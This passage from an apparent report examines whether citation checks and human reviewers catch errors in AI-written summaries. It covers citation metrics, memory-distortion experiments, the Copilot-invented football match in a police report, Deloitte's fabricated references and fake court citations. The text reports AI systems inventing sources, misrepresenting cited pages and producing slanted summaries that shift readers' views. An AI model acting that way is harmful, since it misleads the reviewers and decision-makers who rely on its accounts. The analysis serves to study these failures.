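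The more lenient rules would be dangerous for political texts. The doctor never advised considering a specialist if the symptoms persist, but these rules allow the note to include that advice because it is standard practice. By the same reasoning, a checker could accept "the committee recommends an independent evaluation" because committees in that position usually recommend one. A summary of a contested document has to report what the parties said, even when a reader could reasonably guess the rest.

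### What a citation proves

Many systems attach a citation to every claim, so that a reader or a program can check it against a short passage. Thakur and colleagues' method gives each cited sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It then calculates two scores:

- Precision is the total divided by the number of citations.
- Recall is the total divided by the number of sentences.

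If one sentence has partial support, another has full support and a third has no citation, precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

This method works poorly on disputed texts. Judges saw one passage at a time, so they would rate a sentence such as "The ministry puts the fall at 30 per cent and the auditor at 10" as only partly supported, whether they saw the ministry's press release or the audit. A sentence that gave only one side's figure would be rated fully supported.

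The instructions also suggest asking whether the statement would be accurate with "according to the citation" in front of it. "According to the ministry's press release, the pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent" is accurate, so a summary that states the figure as fact, without attributing it to the ministry, would pass.

Checkers also disagree about which citations are bad. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. Three of the checkers were about equally good at ranking citations from worst to best, but they set different cut-offs. If two of these three each flagged 100 citations, only about 27 to 30 would be flagged by both.

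The proposed remedy is to set the cut-off using examples that people have labelled. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, one could take 99 that are known to be unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and flag every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. This works only if the new citations resemble the labelled ones, so a cut-off based on research papers may fail on parliamentary papers. The method also doesn't limit how many supported citations are wrongly flagged.

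Real links often lead to pages that don't support the claim. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. An LLM judge found that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented the page and 27.1% came from an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog on a medical question. GPT-5 mostly chose suitable sources but misrepresented them in 42% of citations, while a Claude Haiku model misrepresented 12% but chose unsuitable sources for 30%. Answers with more citations tended to represent their sources better but choose worse ones. The researchers could read only 58% of the linked pages, so the true rates may differ.

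A citation can also support a sentence that the model didn't take from it. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026) calls a citation correct if the document entails the statement, and faithful only if the model used the document to write the statement. If a model recalls a figure from training and then finds a page that matches, the citation is correct, but the answer may not take account of the rest of the page.

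Citations also don't show which sources a summary ignored. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that a system can score well for faithfulness while citing the wrong sources. Its metric therefore multiplies the share of claims that are supported by the share of relevant sources that the answer cites. Someone must first decide which sources are relevant. If the audit counts as relevant, a summary of the rent-subsidy dispute that cites the ministry's press release for every sentence but never cites the audit scores 50% instead of 100%.

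A link to the right document doesn't show that the model represented the source fairly. For example, a model might write "The ministry states that the pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent in three districts" and link to the exact sentence in the committee report. If the next sentence in the report adds that the auditor disputes the figure, a checker that processes only the linked sentence won't detect the omission.

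## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The usual safeguard against errors in AI-written text is to have a person read it before anyone relies on it. Reviewers catch some errors but often miss others when they work from memory or judge a text without opening its sources. A wrong summary can also change what they remember.

### A stop sign that became a yield sign

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested this with two 25-second animated clips of a traffic accident. In each, a red car turns right at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who then gets up and meets the driver. The main difference is that one clip shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

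The researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for five summaries of each clip, 20 in all. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), they asked for at least 300 words of neutral, factual description with no speculation. Each summary contained between 7 and 21 errors, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the details the researchers had listed as central. Twelve added something that wasn't in the clip, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles.

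Two short clips and one prompt can't establish a general error rate, even for video. The second part of the study, on human memory, had a much larger sample:

1. Adults in the United States watched one of the clips online.
2. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it. Some summaries named the right road sign and others named the wrong one. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the text and others that a professional transcriber had.
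3. Participants answered 12 questions about the original clip, each with two possible answers. One question was about the sign.

Of the 360 people who started, 331 finished, and the analysis covers the 328 who also passed attention checks.

| Summary that participants read | Correct about the sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading | 44.8% |
| Misleading, labelled as written by AI | 46.3% |
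| Misleading, labelled as written by a person | 43.4% |

The figures for the two labels come from a Russian article about the study, Khusainov's *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026). Neither the label nor a participant's trust in AI or use of chatbots made a significant difference. But if the two labelled groups were about equal in size, each had only around 80 people, so the label could still have improved accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points.

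Participants answered 91.4% of the other questions about the clip correctly, and 96.6% remembered that the accident happened in daylight. SmarterArticles concludes that they had replaced the sign they saw with the one they read about. Some may have, but 44.8% is close to the 50% that guessing would produce. Others may never have noticed the sign, or may have trusted the summary more than their memory.

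The 39-point gap also probably overstates the harm. Everyone read a summary that named a sign, so an accurate summary could remind people of a detail they had forgotten. No group read a summary that left out the sign, so this help can't be separated from the harm done by the misleading version.

Timing may have strengthened the effect too. Sim and colleagues' experiment closely follows one that Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues published in 1978, in which 1,242 people saw slides of an accident and some later received false information about a road sign. SmarterArticles notes that the false information misled people more when they received it just before the test than just after the event. Sim and colleagues had participants read the summary shortly before the test.

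### From video to documents

The source in this experiment was a non-political video. The researchers inserted the wrong sign themselves, into one of the better AI summaries. They did not test omissions, although these were the most striking problem in the first part of their study. People who had watched the accident might well notice that a summary didn't mention the collision.

The experiment is most relevant to people who approve a record of something they saw or heard. A committee clerk who attends a hearing on Monday and checks an AI-written summary on Wednesday is in much the same position as the participants. If the summary attributes a remark to the wrong witness, the clerk may come to remember it that way. The remedy is to check the transcript, because the clerk can remember the rest of the hearing clearly and still be wrong about this detail.

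A similar effect can occur when people have read the original account. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues gave 432 people an accurate written summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report. Errors in such a report could distort both their memory and their view of the incident. The team tested two safeguards, including active review of the report. Spearing and colleagues report in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026) that both gave only partial protection.

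An earlier experiment found a weaker effect. Participants read articles, including one about elections in Thailand, and some then read a misleading AI summary or discussed the article with a misleading chatbot. The summary increased false memories slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. The chatbot increased them more and also made people less confident in their correct memories. A reviewer who questions an assistant about its summary may therefore be more likely to be misled by its mistakes than one who just reads the summary.

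### What readers notice without the source

Many people who read a summary have never seen the source, so they can judge only whether the summary seems right. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, and 58% of that group said poor content was the main sign. Others relied on intuition or common sense. Another 14% of participants didn't know whether a hallucination had ever affected them. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

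These self-reports show which errors people noticed, not how many they missed. But the method people describe would work poorly on the typical errors in contested documents. "The pilot cut evictions by 30 per cent" is clear and plausible, and it reads better than the version that attributes the figure to the ministry, so a reader who looks for poor writing would find nothing wrong.

Readers may not know that a text needs extra checking. Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) could not tell better than chance whether a research abstract came from a person, a model, or a person whose text a model had edited. They identified only about 10% of abstracts as entirely AI-written.

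Scepticism about AI summaries gives readers limited protection from their influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews said that they trusted the reviews more and usually sided with them when the two conflicted, but the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it first. Warning such readers that AI makes mistakes would only repeat what they already believe. *First Impressions* suggests prompting them to consider how the summary has affected their decision.

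A one-sided summary can change political opinions without containing any obvious error. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 people search results on one of four publicly debated topics. Some pages included an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms, and others had no summary. Seeing a summary moved people's attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its position. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle. About a fifth of participants misreported whether they had seen an AI summary.

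This experiment measured the slant's influence on readers, not whether they would have spotted it if asked to look for it. Framing also affected behaviour in a study of product reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive.

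### How much time a proper check takes

Checking a summary carefully can take more time than the summary saves. A 300-page inquiry report has roughly 100,000 words, which take about seven hours to read at 240 words a minute. A one-page summary takes two minutes. If the summary has 20 sentences with page references and each takes three minutes to look up, a reviewer can check them all in an hour. But to be sure that nothing important is missing from the summary, the reviewer has to read the whole report.

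Busy reviewers may check only a sample of sentences. Suppose 3 of 20 sentences are wrong, 3 being the average number of errors in the flawed answers about TikTok described earlier. A reviewer who checks 5 sentences at random has a 60% chance of including at least one error, and checking 10 raises the chance to 89%. If only one sentence is wrong, the chances fall to 25% and 50%. These chances hold only if the reviewer recognises every error on seeing the source passage.

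Software can make the lookup faster. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which highlighting the relevant source text reduced editing time for legal experts and increased their trust. Neither result measures how many errors the experts found. If highlighting makes people trust a summary more than it deserves, they could finish sooner because they check less.

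The deposition study argues that highlighting also leaves reviewers with most of the work, since they still have to choose a draft summary and correct it. The study's system breaks the deposition into small facts, matches them with facts in the summaries and suggests corrections.

Reviewers can find missing points when the task requires them to read the source. Those who checked the UK government's Consult tool found such points, but they were reading one short answer at a time, which is far easier than checking one page against a 300-page source.

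The order in which reviewers read may also matter. As the previous section described, human judges of citations agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its verdict first. A reviewer who reads the source and notes its main points before opening the summary has independent notes to compare it with.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group met to decide whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police recommended giving them no tickets. The force's intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. Warren (2026) reports in *UK police blame Microsoft Copilot for intelligence mistake* that Microsoft's Copilot had hallucinated the match and the force had included it without checking.

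The police should have checked the claim before the report reached the advisory group. A list of West Ham's past matches would have been enough to check it. The supporters did not get tickets to the Aston Villa match, which went ahead in November.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, then repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. The government had asked Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, to investigate. Another interviewee told his inquiry that the false statement came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The trade site Commsrisk quotes this passage from Cooke's interim report, along with Guildford's January 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, in which he admitted the use of Copilot.

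Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for an existing belief, had influenced the force's recommendation (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). This may help explain why nobody questioned the invented match, because a reviewer who already thinks a decision is right has less reason to check a detail that supports it.

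Scott Green, who took over as acting chief constable, accepted all the inspectorate's findings, including that the force had overstated its evidence. He suspended use of Copilot and referred the force to the police conduct watchdog, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*.

The invented match was easy to disprove, but the wider evidence took far more work to assess, and few summaries of disputed evidence will be checked as thoroughly. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, told the Home Secretary that Cooke's team had interviewed Dutch police commanders who handled Maccabi Tel Aviv's 2024 match in Amsterdam. The team also interviewed the Israeli embassy's chargé d'affaires, a representative of the local Jewish community and the head of the UK's football policing unit.

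OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), a later AI-generated entry on an incident monitor, itself distorts the case slightly. It states that police used Copilot "to draft a report" and that the report's false information led to the ban. The inspectorate instead described a search that produced one false statement, and it found that confirmation bias had influenced the recommendation. The entry gets the names and the outcome right, so a reader who doesn't know the inspectorate's findings would have little reason to doubt it.

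### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to independently review a system that automatically penalises people who receive unemployment benefits. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that don't exist, and neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication.

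Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, pointed out several errors in Deloitte's report in August, and the press reported them. In an enquiry to DEWR, a journalist questioned works that the report attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, including a supposed book about the welfare agency Centrelink. The Department of Finance also learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens, who had questioned officials in the Senate, in their press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*.

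DEWR replaced the report with a corrected version. The notice for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) found that more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes had been deleted and the reference list rewritten. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of its A$440,000 contract. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) sent the department a letter of apology.

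Removing false references makes a report's reference list more reliable, but it doesn't show whether the report describes the remaining sources accurately. To check that, someone would have to read each source and compare it with the text that cites it.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have the longest public record of AI errors that got past a responsible professional. *AI Hallucination Cases*, compiled by the lawyer and data scientist Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026).

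Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The list has therefore grown by about five cases a day since then. Some of the growth may come from older decisions that contributors found later, since Charlotin relies partly on the public to send them in.

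The count can't show how often lawyers' AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Charlotin leaves out false citations that no court has addressed, so the number of filings with invented material must be higher than his count. He also includes a few cases where a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

Lawyers have strong reasons to check for errors, because their names are on the filings and judges can penalise them. Yet Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* notes that the errors have persisted despite court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Specialist tools haven't eliminated them either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that use RAG hallucinated 17–33% of the time.

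The same article mentions that one US state changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A database search can confirm that a case exists, but checking that the filing represents it accurately requires reading the judgment, and two lawyers may disagree about what it stands for. Most of the cases on Charlotin's list involve fake citations, although some involve other kinds of invented argument. Courts can prove that a cited case was invented much more easily than they can prove that it was misdescribed, so the list doesn't show that invented cases are more common.

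### Why a missing dissent is harder to notice

Different errors in a summary of the invented committee report would need very different amounts of work to find:

| Error in the summary | What a reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|
| It cites an evaluation that doesn't exist | A search of a catalogue |
| It invents a quotation from the auditor | A search of the report for those words |
| It states the ministry's 30 per cent as fact | The right passage, and attention to who is making the claim |
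| It leaves out Ms Oren's dissent | The whole report, or prior knowledge that she dissented |
| It gives 1 June as the ministry's deadline without comment | The right passage, and the ability to see a second reading |

A reviewer can check a false citation by looking up the name or title. Rudge could spot the problem in Deloitte's report without access to the department's files. A lost attribution is harder to catch. A search for "30 per cent" finds the figure in the committee report, and a hurried reviewer may stop there without checking whose figure it was. If the summary omits the dissent, nothing in it would prompt a reviewer to look for one.

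People also agree on what counts as an invented book. Once someone shows that a title isn't in any catalogue, the writer has no defence, and a client can ask for a refund. But whoever left out Ms Oren's dissent could say that the summary had to be short.

Invented citations also tend to harm someone who can complain. An opposing lawyer gains from exposing a fake case, and a scholar may recognise a false entry under a colleague's name. Ms Oren would notice her missing dissent if she read the summary, so sending a draft to the people whose positions it describes is an easy way to find such omissions. Some of them will also object to accurate sentences they dislike, so someone still has to check the complaints against the report. In a consultation with 100,000 responses, the people whose point is missing may never see the summary, and they cannot know how many others made the same point.
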